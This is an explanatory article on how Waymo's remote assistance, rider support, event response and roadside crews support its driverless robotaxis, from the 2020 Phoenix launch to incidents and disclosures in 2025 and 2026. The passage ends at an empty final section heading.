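# Waymo's remote assistance and fleet response in its driverless Phoenix service

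## What Waymo said about human help when driverless rides opened in Phoenix

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, develops self-driving cars and runs a taxi service with them. On October 8, 2020, it opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Nobody sat behind the wheel, and Waymo said nobody steered the cars remotely. Remote staff could answer queries from a car's software, other staff could talk to passengers, and crews could travel to a car that had stopped. People have argued ever since about how much that help matters and whether a service that has it should be called "fully driverless".

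### The launch

Waymo had carried passengers around Phoenix since 2017, mostly with an employee in the driver's seat who could take over. From the summer of 2019 it also sent cars with empty front seats to a few hundred "early riders", who had signed agreements not to discuss their trips publicly, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). Before the pandemic Waymo gave 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, of which 5 to 10 percent, or between 50 and 200, had no driver.

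Waymo announced the October launch in a blog post, *Waymo is opening its fully driverless service to the general public in Phoenix* (2020). Existing customers of Waymo One, its ride-hailing service, could now bring friends and family and share the experience openly. New customers would follow within weeks, and in the near term every ride would be driverless. The driverless cars kept to about 50 square miles, half of the area around Chandler, Gilbert, Mesa and Tempe that Waymo served with drivers aboard. KTVU's *Waymo removing backup drivers from its autonomous vehicles* (2020) reported that Bloomberg News put the fleet at more than 300 Chrysler Pacifica minivans, but that Waymo did not disclose how many would run without a driver.

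*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb and Smith, 2020), which the company published later that month, reported that Waymo's software had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads. Only 74,000 of those miles were driverless.

### Who counts as driving

Waymo's claims about its remote staff depend on terms defined in J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels. Webb and Smith quoted the 2018 edition. The standard's central term is the *dynamic driving task*, which means everything required in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. It covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination and the waypoints. An *automated driving system*, or ADS, is the hardware and software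 that can do the whole task. Waymo calls its own the Waymo Driver.

At *Level 4*, the system does all the driving within set conditions, without expecting a person to take over. If a part fails or the weather exceeds the car's design limits, the car must bring itself to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state. Webb and Smith described a range of such responses. After a total failure, the lower-level computers apply the brakes. After a milder fault, the car can drive to a better spot, such as a side street, and park there to wait for a roadside crew.

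One reason Waymo wanted no human fallback was its 2012 test of a Level 3 system, which drove itself in a single freeway lane but needed a person ready to take control immediately. Waymo (2020) wrote in its September *Waymo Safety Report* that people trusted the system too much and did not watch the road carefully enough to take over safely. A remote driver on standby would raise the same problem and would also depend on a wireless link.

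In *remote driving*, or teleoperation, a person somewhere else does some or all of the driving task. In *remote assistance*, that person gives information or advice to a car that continues to drive itself. Waymo later used this contrast as the title of a blog post, *Advice, not control* (2026). Webb and Smith quoted no SAE definition for either term in 2020, so the distinction has to be based on the driving task itself. It is less clear when a remote worker tells a car what an object is, because SAE counts recognising and classifying objects as part of the driving task. Waymo says the car treats the worker's reply as extra information and still makes every driving decision.

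The company's definition of "driverless" is based on that position. Webb and Smith used the word for trips in which the ADS controls the vehicle throughout and no human driver, in the car or remote, is expected to do any of the driving. This is stricter than SAE's definition, which concerns only the people on board. Read literally, SAE's definition would count an empty car with a remote driver as driverless, and Webb and Smith pointed out in a footnote that theirs does not. In the same footnote they wrote that the company's Fleet Response team can give the ADS "information and direction". So a trip could involve any number of exchanges with remote staff and still be driverless in Waymo's sense. The 74,000 driverless miles had no human driver, but they may have included human help.

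### What Waymo published

In its launch post, Waymo described the "vehicle operator" who had monitored earlier public rides from inside the car. It said it planned to bring such operators back on some trips once it had fitted barriers between the front and rear seats. The post did not mention the remote staff.

The September Safety Report, published before the launch, briefly describes remote help without using the terms "fleet response" or "remote assistance". In the passage on cybersecurity, Waymo wrote that cars can contact the operations team to learn more about road conditions, and that they remain responsible for the driving task while they do so. Waymo also wrote there that its cars do not rely on a constant connection to operate safely. If that is true, their safety cannot depend on anyone at the other end of the connection. Most of the report's discussion of human help concerns Rider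 Support, whose staff passengers could reach with a button, and the specialists who would respond after a crash.

Waymo addressed human help in a second blog post later in October, *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations*. It stated that members of the public were hailing cars with no human driver in control, "either in the vehicle or remotely". In the post's only sentence on fleet response, Waymo said that the Waymo Driver handles the entire driving task, and that the team can confirm what the system sees and provide additional information.

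Webb and Smith describe the team's role in more detail in a paper that Waymo released with that post. They make five claims about it in a single paragraph.

The car's software starts the exchange by contacting the team when it recognises an unexpected situation, and it asks only about things it has already detected. This limits what staff can do for safety as much as it limits their control. If the sensors miss a cyclist altogether, the car sends no question, and by this account no one on the team would catch the mistake.

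Staff then confirm what the system sees, or add context. Webb and Smith gave no example, but Nathaniel Fairfield, who led the team overseeing the decision-making part of Waymo's onboard software, had given one to The Verge in December 2019. When people are loading and unloading a moving van with its doors open, the car cannot work out whether the van is about to leave or will stay for a while. A person can tell in a moment and send the answer. *Waymo's driverless car* (Hawkins, 2019) quotes Fairfield as saying, "These folks don't joystick the car or anything like that," and that the signal is "not really a command to the car". The word "really" is a fair hedge, because the answer can settle what the car does next. If the van will stay, the car will presumably look for a way around it, though the car works out how to do that itself.

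Hawkins took a driverless ride for the same article, and the car went right where it should have gone left. A Waymo spokesperson later said the car had calculated that it could not change lanes in time and had rerouted immediately. No one from the rider assistance team spoke during the trip. It is only one ride, but it fits the company's account that the car handles ordinary driving errors without contacting anyone.

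Remote staff may also direct the car to pull over and stop. This is the strongest power that Waymo acknowledged in 2020, and the company left it out of the blog post. Webb and Smith gave the example of a road closure far ahead, where the car needs to wait for further direction. An instruction to stop is more than information, which is presumably why they wrote "direction" in the footnote, but it still falls short of driving. Passengers had a "Pull Over" button that did much the same thing by making the car stop at the nearest safe place, and few people would say that a passenger who presses it has driven the car.

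Webb and Smith state without qualification that staff cannot control the vehicle remotely, and they add that Waymo does not use teleoperation. The company later described a tool for moving a stopped car, which casts more doubt on the claim about remote control than on any other.

The last claim is that the ADS does not require remote assistance for anything safety-critical or latency-sensitive. Latency is the time a message takes to travel between the car and the remote worker. Waymo's cars used roads in the Phoenix area where traffic moves at 45 miles an hour, or 66 feet every second. A person who saw a hazard over a delayed video link, and whose reply then had to travel back, would often be too late to brake for it. The car therefore has to handle such moments alone, and the backup computers, brakes and steering that Waymo described are meant to let it do so. The claim covers only whether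 the system requires help in a dangerous moment, and it does not rule out harm from a remote worker's wrong answer at a calmer time.

All five are claims about design, and Waymo published little that would have let an outsider check them in 2020. Webb and Smith wrote that the company applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding dangerous interactions between the parts of a complex system, to fleet response as well as to the car. It also wrote requirements for the team's work and tested them. But they did not disclose the results of those tests, how many people worked in fleet response, where they worked, how often cars contacted them or how long a car waited for a reply. They called it important to track the trips that cars could not complete, but gave no figure for those either.

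### How the press described remote staff

Most launch coverage appeared before Webb and Smith's paper, and reporters gave their readers rather different pictures.

The Verge's account was probably the most influential. In *Waymo will allow more people to ride in its fully driverless vehicles*, Hawkins (2020) wrote that a remote team watched real-time feeds from each vehicle's eight cameras and could help "with the push of a button" when the software needed a person to look at something. Hawkins added that Waymo insisted these people would not be "joy-sticking" the cars. Input also reported that staff would watch each car's cameras.

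Constantly watching the cars is a different job from responding when one requests help. Eight cameras on each of 300 minivans would produce 2,400 feeds, and Webb and Smith did not describe a team that watches them all. Waymo did some monitoring, since its second post mentions "monitoring and support functions" in its fleet operations, but the company did not explain what that involved. Hawkins also wrote that the car would make "most of the driving decisions itself". Waymo claimed that the car makes all of them, and the case for calling the service driverless depends on that difference.

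The description changed again as other outlets repeated it. Engadget's *Waymo offers public rides in driverless cars in Phoenix*, drawing on The Verge, reported that remote employees could "step in if something goes awry". That sounds much like taking over. KTVU reported the opposite, that nobody watching remotely could take over and drive in an emergency. This matches what Waymo later published, but the story did not mention what remote staff could do, so a reader might easily have concluded that there were none. Robitzki's *Waymo Ditches Human Safety Drivers in Its Self-Driving Taxis*, citing Ars Technica, came closer to the eventual paper by reporting that a stuck car can call for help from a person overseeing the trip remotely.

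Bloomberg News covered the fleet, the service area and the chief executive's remarks but did not mention remote assistance. The Nation Thailand's *Waymo to launch fully driverless service to the public* (2020) described remote monitoring only as a way to check whether the cars were clean.

A few writers already doubted that the rides were fully driverless. Engadget thought that the remote employees might put riders at ease but added "a wrinkle" to the claim. Stuff (2020) said that the taxis were not entirely driverless, and pointed to the "remote operators" behind them. The disagreement was partly about terms. In its second October post, Waymo said that 65,000 miles of fully autonomous driving had had "no remote operators", and also introduced the fleet response team. Waymo used "remote operator" to mean someone who drove the car from a distance, while Stuff used it for the people who were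 there to help the car.

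## How a remote assistance request works and how it can fail

Waymo's 2020 safety paper covers fleet response in one paragraph. Waymo's blog post *Fleet response* (May 2024) gives a fuller account, with videos and pictures of the agents' screens. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's global head of operations, added more in a letter of February 17, 2026 to Senator Edward Markey, who had sent questions about remote staff to seven self-driving companies. The post and the letter describe one system for Waymo's whole fleet, not one specific to Phoenix.

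### From question to answer

The car's software sends a request when it encounters something ambiguous. McNamara wrote that it may send a question even when it "can confidently proceed", as an extra check. Waymo's system then matches the request with an available agent who has passed a certification test for that kind of question. Each agent's account gives access only to the tools their certificates cover, and agents cannot change those permissions themselves.

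The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected around it. Agents can also rewind the video. They probably need to do this often, because they do not follow particular cars and know nothing about a trip until a question arrives. On live video, a van that parked ten minutes ago looks much like one that stopped ten seconds ago. An object that the sensors missed will also be missing from the 3D picture, so the agent would have to spot it on the video.

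Meanwhile the car keeps driving or waiting and continues to work on the problem. According to McNamara, it resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. McNamara gave no percentage, and Waymo treats the number of requests as confidential, so nobody outside the company can tell how many requests agents answer. When an agent does answer, the average time from question to reply is "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the agent's thinking time.

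The car can then follow the advice, wait before following it, or reject it. McNamara pointed to a video in the 2024 post in which an agent has suggested a route and the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make space, the agent proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does. Waymo checks every software release to make sure the car rejects unsafe paths. Sometimes a stopped car cannot get going again even with advice, and a roadside crew has to fetch it.

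The agent then returns to a pool and waits for a question from another car. Waymo logs every exchange and measures agents on correctness and handling time. These measures can conflict, because checking the video a second time makes an answer safer but slower. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain before taking live requests again.

### How far an answer shapes the driving

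Some requests, such as checking whether anyone is in the car or whether the cabin is clean, have almost nothing to do with driving. Among the requests that do affect driving, yes-or-no questions leave the most decisions to the software, because the agent states a fact about the scene and the software determines how the car responds. The moving van that Fairfield described in 2019 is an example.

An answer about a closed lane constrains the car a little more. In Waymo's example, a car approaches a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern. The software detects the cones but cannot determine which lane they close, so it sends that question to an agent. The agent's answer rules out one lane, but the software still selects from the remaining lanes and controls when the car merges.

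Agents can also go beyond describing the road and recommend that the car use a particular lane.

In the most complex cases, an agent proposes a path, which can include a manoeuvre the car would not normally attempt. Waymo's illustration shows a car on a narrow, blocked street where a truck needs to get through. The agent's guidance helps the car make more room for the truck, apparently by using a private driveway, which Waymo's cars do not normally drive across.

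The distinction between assistance and driving is less clear when an agent proposes a path. SAE counts planning manoeuvres as part of the dynamic driving task, and proposing a path is planning in the ordinary sense. Waymo responds that the car evaluates the path, determines whether and when to take it, and does all the steering and braking. The terminology supports Waymo, because a proposed path is still advice if the car can reject it. But few readers of Waymo's October 2020 blog post would have guessed that staff might propose a route over someone's driveway, if staff could already do so then.

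### Delay and lost connections

Waymo puts the median one-way latency at about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 35 miles an hour, a car travels about 2.3 metres (8 feet) in the shorter time and 3.9 metres (13 feet) in the longer one. A remote driver would face the delay in both directions. If the latency were the same each way, the car would move 4.7 or 7.8 metres before it began to respond, plus whatever distance it covered while the driver reacted.

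A network delay of a quarter of a second hardly matters when a stopped car needs to know whether a lane is closed, and the agent takes far longer than that to think. If a reply takes three seconds, a car still moving at 35 miles an hour will travel about 47 metres (154 feet) in that time, and a faster network would barely shorten that distance. Meanwhile, the car has to slow down, stop or resolve the problem without help.

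*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cited research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It also raised the concern that slow links could leave agents advising on an outdated scene, but acknowledged that no research or federal standard had identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance. McNamara had argued that physical distance matters much less than the route through the network, since Waymo's two US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office replied that the overseas latency is two-thirds higher, which is true, but the extra tenth of a second is small compared with a reply time of several seconds.

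The lack of a worst-case figure for delay is a better reason for concern. Markey had asked for one, but Waymo gave only medians, which half of all messages exceed. May Mobility, another self-driving company, reported a usual range of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. If Waymo's delays vary similarly, some of its agents occasionally see a scene delayed by much more than the published medians.

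If the connection becomes unstable or drops, the car should find a safe place and pull over by itself. Agents have instructions to escalate any serious delay they notice. If a whole centre goes down, the system moves its work to another. Waymo handles collisions separately. It designed its collision alerts to reach staff in about 100 milliseconds so that they can confirm the crash, but the car should pull over whether or not they do.

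Markey's office saw the pull-over rule as proof that the cars rely on timely human information. The cars do rely on it to complete a trip, but the rule doesn't show that they need the link to stay safe, because pulling over is supposed to work without one. The office made a stronger point when it noted that the rule assumes a car can always get off the road unaided. A car that loses its link on a blocked, narrow street may have nowhere to go, and other drivers then have to deal with it.

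An intruder could also misuse a working connection. To guard against this, Waymo encrypts the traffic, requires hardware-based authentication and bans personal devices from the operations floor. If a malicious instruction still gets through, the car can reject it, just as it can reject a mistaken one.

### The school bus in Austin

That defence did not prevent a violation in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. On March 3, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, released a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

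Shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up children on a road with two through lanes in each direction and no divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. The car behind did the same, and there was no crash.

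The car had correctly stopped for the bus before it received remote assistance, and it would have obeyed the law if it had waited for the bus to leave. The remote assistant's answer appears to have led it to pass the bus illegally, though the NTSB's account gives the order of events but not the software's reasoning.

Markey's office wrote that the event casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's promise was narrower, since McNamara wrote only that the car can reject suggestions and that Waymo designed it to refuse unsafe paths. A car can check a proposed path against its own sensors and wait if a cyclist is in the way. A "No" about a bus's signals is much harder to check, because the car sent the question to settle that point. The car is therefore probably least able to reject advice when it most needs an answer. A yes or no may leave more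 of the driving to the software than a proposed path does, but one wrong answer was apparently enough to cause this event.

In the Austin incident, the decision whether to drive past a bus that was loading children seems to have depended on a member of staff, and that decision is safety-critical by any normal standard. The incident is still consistent with a strict reading of Webb and Smith's claim that the system does not *require* remote assistance for anything safety-critical, because the car stopped without help and could have stayed where it was.

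In an earlier filing about school buses, Waymo said its cars' sensors keep scanning for people while passing a bus, so detecting a child who stepped out would not have depended on the agent's answer. This reduces the danger but does not remove it, since a child can emerge from behind a bus too late for any car to stop.

Markey's office also asked whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether a slow link had delivered an outdated view. Neither seems a likely explanation, because the agent was in Michigan, where the median delay is the shorter of Waymo's two figures, and the car was standing still. The NTSB's account does not explain why the agent answered "No", and the agency had not determined a probable cause when it published the account.

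Waymo had already tried to fix a different school bus problem. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the company traced a series of violations to a software release dated August 20, 2025. Cars that were stopping for a school bus would sometimes calculate that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drive on. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. It finished installing the fix on November 17, eight weeks before the January event. The filing did not mention remote assistance, and changing the software's priorities would not stop an agent from giving it wrong information.

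It is unclear how many other violations involved an agent, and some may have been caused by software alone. On November 9, 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, and said that most of the incidents it was examining happened after Waymo had finished installing it (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Markey had asked Waymo to describe every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Five weeks after the Austin event, McNamara declined, saying that such logs are confidential business information. Waymo publishes the narratives in its collision reports, but they would not include an agent's wrong answer that led to no collision. The Austin error became public because federal investigators were already looking into the school bus violations.

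### Moving a stopped car

McNamara's letter also disclosed a tool that comes closer to remote driving than anything Waymo had described in 2020. It is for a car stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained member of the Event Response Team, Waymo's senior US-based remote staff, could prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 miles an hour and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of traffic. McNamara wrote that nobody had used the tool outside training.

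Webb and Smith had ruled out both remote control and teleoperation. McNamara likewise wrote that Waymo "has not used" remote driving and that no one can start driving a car from a distance. These statements are hard to reconcile completely with the tool. Speed and steering are the core of the driving task, and the tool sets both once a person decides that the car should move. The word "prompt" suggests that the software still carries out the movement and might refuse it. It is unclear from the letter whether the software watches for obstacles and can stop the car by itself. If so, the tool is an unusually specific kind of advice, but otherwise the person is driving the car at low speed.

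The 2020 statement may well have been accurate when Waymo made it, since the letter gives no date for the tool. The tool was also less needed on the suburban roads of the original Phoenix service than on freeways. Its limit of 2 miles an hour makes latency much less dangerous than it would be at normal speed, because the car covers less than a foot in the 300 milliseconds that a round trip to a US centre would typically take. Tesla, by comparison, told Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

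Waymo has since given remote staff a larger role in handling freeway hazards, partly because of incidents in Phoenix. In April 2026, Waymo cars there drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times. Seven more cars entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the resulting recall, which consisted mainly of software changes that help the car recognise such zones and slow down. Waymo also made operational changes to allow "more Remote Assistance capability" when a car enters one.

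Waymo did not specify what the new capability is, or whether it lets agents act before the car sends a question. This matters because a car that has not recognised a construction zone has nothing to trigger a question about it. Waymo listed remote assistance among its responses to a safety defect, so it evidently expects that help to reduce a risk, even though the cars may not require it in the sense of the 2020 paper.

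### The 2025 audit

Waymo's main outside evidence for its account is an audit by TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, which Waymo announced in November 2025. The auditors reviewed the training of remote assistance agents and how the programme works in practice, and spent several days at one of its facilities. According to McNamara, they also examined cybersecurity and whether the agents' work met the definition of remote assistance or amounted to remote driving. They concluded that Waymo's policies and practices followed a 2023 best-practice document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme affiliated with SAE.

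Waymo's announcement does not identify who commissioned or paid for the audit, but it was presumably Waymo, whose chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, called the audit "a fundamental part of our safety strategy". The definitions used in the audit also came from the industry. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, led the effort to write them, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. This is fairly common in technical standards and does not make the audit worthless. The auditors watched agents at work for several days and had a much better view than any reporter or senator has had, so their finding that the work was assistance and not driving deserves some weight.

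The auditors, though, checked whether Waymo follows a recognised procedure. An agent who has the approved training and the right certificate, and who uses the right tool, can still give the wrong answer. Waymo's summary includes no error rate, no figure for how often cars reject bad advice, and no test of what happens when an agent confidently tells a car something false. It also does not mention the 2 mph tool, so it is unclear whether the auditors considered that tool when they classified the programme.

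## Rider support, event response and roadside crews

Fleet response agents answer queries that the car sends. Other Waymo staff talk to passengers, deal with the police after a crash, or drive out to a car that is stuck. News reports often call all of them "remote operators" or "remote assistants", which makes it hard to tell who did what when a ride went wrong.

California's rules also used one name for several jobs. In April 2018, Waymo applied to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test cars with nobody at the wheel. The DMV required a link between each car and a "remote operator", who could talk to passengers if something failed. The rules allowed the operator to drive the car remotely but did not require it. Waymo's application, *Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Tester Program* (2018), split the role between fleet response specialists and rider support agents. A footnote stated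 that Waymo had no remote driving and did not intend to introduce any. Waymo already had driverless cars in Phoenix, and many of the 52 minivans on the form had Arizona plates, so the application is probably a fair guide to how Waymo staffed the early Phoenix service.

### Rider support

Passengers can reach rider support from the car's screen or through the app, but agents often contact them first. When the car's software detects that something has interrupted a trip, an agent calls through the car's speakers or rings the passenger's phone. In 2018, fleet response specialists could also ask rider support agents to contact a passenger in an emergency.

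The agents explain the delay and find out whether the car can continue. If it can't, they send a roadside crew and stay on the line until it arrives. They advise passengers to stay seated with their belts fastened, although Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that riders can use their own judgement and get out. The agents also speak to police officers through the car's speakers.

These agents have little control over the car. Under the 2018 programme, they trained for two weeks, mostly on handling calls and following a guidebook of procedures and scripts. Fleet response specialists trained for three weeks and learned how the driving system works and how to use the tool that sends it advice. *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* (Lake, 2025) describes a customer whose car drove him in circles and almost made him late for a flight. The passenger's video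 shows that customer service could do little to stop it.

Remote agents also cannot physically wake a passenger. A man in Los Angeles fell asleep on a six-minute ride and woke nearly an hour after it had ended, when firefighters opened the door. According to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Dozens of Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep*, a remote Waymo assistant had repeatedly tried to wake him through the speakers before calling 911. Waymo often follows this procedure, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Riders Are Falling Asleep, Finding Trash, Giving Birth*. Austin's emergency services received 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and only about 3 percent of these calls end with a trip to hospital.

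That is a lot of false alarms, but the agent's choice is harder than it looks from the figure. Through a camera and speaker, a drunk passenger who is fast asleep may seem just like one who has stopped responding for a medical reason. A taxi driver could find out in seconds, but Waymo's agents have to send someone else, and so far that has often meant an ambulance or fire crew.

### The Event Response Team

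In 2018, Waymo divided emergency work between its two remote teams. Fleet response specialists received the alert when a car detected a collision, and called 911 if the crash seemed serious enough. Rider support answered a hotline for police and firefighters. By 2026, the Event Response Team handled such events. According to McNamara, the team responded to collisions, spoke with police and riders, arranged towing and collected data for regulators. The data included photographs, police reports and sensor logs.

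Either a crash alert from the car or an officer at the scene can bring in the team. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo's operations staff can confirm to first responders that a car will not move. They can also explain how to disengage the driving system, disconnect the power or take manual control. The officer has to carry out these steps because the staff cannot drive the car away.

### Roadside Assistance

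Rider support decides whether a passenger needs a roadside crew. Waymo tells customers on a support page that the crew will arrive "within a few minutes", and the car's screen shows the roadside specialist's name, picture and location. The specialist unlocks the car from outside, gets into the driver's seat and drives the passenger to the drop-off point. A person then performs the entire dynamic driving task, so the rest of the trip is not driverless even by Waymo's definition.

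Waymo does not say how often it sends roadside crews to its cars. One frequent rider, Joel Johnson, estimated in ABC15's *What happens when a Waymo gets confused?* that crews had come to his rides four or five times in 2,400 miles, or once every 480 to 600 miles. Johnson doubted that he was a typical rider, and one person's total can't give a rate for the fleet.

### What Waymo means by monitoring

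On the same support page, Waymo tells riders, "We monitor all of our active cars". Yet McNamara told Senator Markey that remote assistance agents "do not continuously monitor a vehicle or set of vehicles".

McNamara's account and Waymo's promise to riders can both be true. McNamara was describing individual agents, who wait for questions and do not look for driving mistakes, while the promise covers the company as a whole. Software can track where every car is, whether it has stopped and whether a part has failed, then alert a person when something is wrong, so no one has to watch the video from each car. Rider support, for example, learns of interrupted trips through this kind of monitoring.

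The 2018 application is harder to reconcile with McNamara's letter. In the application, Waymo wrote that two teams "continuously monitor our fleet". One was fleet response, whose specialists were responsible for monitoring the "status" of the cars in real time. Perhaps the job changed as the fleet grew from dozens of cars to thousands, or perhaps "status" only ever meant what a dashboard shows. The DMV's form also required Waymo to explain how it would monitor every car, so the company had a good reason to use the word "monitor" in 2018, though by 2026 it could suggest that the cars needed watching.

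### The ride stranded in Chandler

On May 3, 2021, Johnson was filming a driverless ride in Chandler for his YouTube channel when the minivan came to a row of traffic cones. His video is still the clearest public record of how fleet response, rider support and a roadside crew worked together in the Phoenix service, though they coordinated poorly that day.

The van needed to turn right onto a multilane road, but cones closed the nearest lane. It paused at the stop sign. A rider support agent told Johnson that a roadside crew was on its way and advised him to stay seated with his belt on. Johnson later said that he had called support, but Engadget's *Waymo had to rescue an autonomous van that was confused* reported that a Waymo representative had contacted him.

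ABC17 News' *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*, a CNN story, describes what happened next. The van completed the turn and stopped, blocking part of a lane. Four minutes later it backed up slightly and blocked more of the road, so other drivers had to cross a double yellow line to get past. Construction workers removed a cone from its path, but it still didn't move. The van drove off while the agent was explaining that help was coming, and the agent asked, "Are we moving?" The agent either had no live view of what the van was doing or was not looking at it.

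The van stopped again among more cones, and the roadside crew caught up. As a crew member approached, the van drove a short distance away again. The agent sounded incredulous, according to Creative Collaboration's *When a self-driving car doesn't know what to do* (2021). At the next stop, the crew member opened the front door and got behind the wheel. He drove Johnson to his destination, about 20 minutes late, and Waymo refunded the fare.

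BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help* reports that the van drove away from the crew twice. In both the CNN story and Creative Collaboration, the van first drove off before the crew arrived, so it would have driven away from the crew only once.

Waymo said that the car had detected an unusual situation and asked a remote specialist for help, and that incorrect guidance from the fleet response team had made it hard for the car to resume its route. Waymo declined to tell CNN what the guidance was. Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, guessed in *Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation* that staff might have told the car that the cones weren't there or that the road had only one lane.

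CNN reported that the guidance was meant to revise the van's trajectory. If that is accurate, remote staff were already influencing the van's path seven months after the Phoenix launch, not just identifying objects for it. It is less clear how much of the later trouble came from their mistake. Bad advice could explain why the van stopped in an awkward place, but not obviously why it kept leaving just as help arrived.

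Templeton argued that Waymo should allow remote driving in rare cases like this one. A simpler remedy would have been to keep the van still. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of South Carolina, told CNN he was surprised that nobody had sent a command to stop it so that the crew could take over. Waymo had written in its October 2020 safety paper that remote staff could direct a car to pull over and stop. It is unclear whether anyone tried this, or whether the van could not find a suitable place to pull over among the cones.

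Waymo said that the car's driving system had "operated the vehicle safely" until the crew arrived, and that it had since improved its operational process. The van did not hit anyone, but it forced other drivers to cross the centre line and rolled away from a man who was trying to get in. Johnson, who continued to ride with Waymo and to defend it, said in Autoblog's *Waymo is 99% of the way to self-driving cars* (2021) that the van rolling away "definitely seemed like a dangerous situation".

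### The San Francisco power cut

In Chandler, one car received a bad answer from remote assistance. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights in the affected area went dark. Many cars then waited too long for remote assistance to respond.

Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car first requests confirmation from a remote agent that it may go. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explained that it had adopted this check "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. The check causes little delay when only a few cars request it. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars waited at intersections until an agent replied. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m.

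Waymo initially treated the number of stoppages as confidential, then disclosed it in a filing of January 30, 2026. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the cars drove on by themselves, though many may have moved only after an agent replied. People retrieved the cars in the remaining cases. Waymo cautioned that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, since ordinary congestion could also cause them.

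Even so, the filing doesn't fully fit the company's usual account of remote assistance. McNamara wrote that cars resolve most questions before an agent answers, but these cars were designed to wait for an agent. That caution made sense at a single intersection but jammed traffic across a neighbourhood. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith used the event to argue that SAE should set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests for assistance and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, which should reduce the number of questions they send.

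The phone line for emergency services failed as well. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. At a hearing in March 2026, the city's emergency management director said first responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. A roadside crew can drive only one car at a time, and must first get through the gridlock to reach it.

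### After the Santa Monica collision

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with no passengers hit a nine-year-old who had run into the road between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), puts the car's speed at 17 mph before it braked. The child reported minor injuries. An agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The agent was probably on the Event Response Team, though the NTSB does not specify the team.

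McNamara's description says a car that detects a collision should pull over with or without confirmation from staff, but this one stopped in its lane, and the NTSB mentions its move to the kerb only after the agent's directions. Waiting may have been right, because a car that moves off immediately could injure someone lying beside it. But if the car was waiting for the agent, a person in Michigan helped decide when it was safe to clear a road in California.

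### Police officers as the nearest driver

Early on March 1, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped sideways across the road, in front of an ambulance, while trying to make a U-turn near the scene of a mass shooting. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reconstructed the episode from a bystander's video. A police officer scanned a code on the side of the car to reach Waymo's specialists and got into the driver's seat about 30 seconds later. With their help, he disengaged the driving system and drove the car into a parking garage. The whole process took almost a minute.

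Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes. That is far better than 53 minutes on hold, and the remote staff seem to have done their job. But the ambulance had to look for another route, and the plan worked only because an officer was free to deal with a parked taxi during a mass shooting. Police said the delay had no serious consequences.

Waymo's own staff have sometimes asked first responders to move stuck cars. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* describes a fire that closed a road near Redwood City, California, where a Waymo employee asked officers to drive a stuck car away and arrange transport for its passenger. TechCrunch found at least six cases in which first responders had to move Waymo cars out of traffic during emergencies. WTAG's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026) reported that in July 2026 NHTSA told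 robotaxi companies to stop their cars from blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of the month.

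## What the staffing disclosures show, and whether the service is fully driverless

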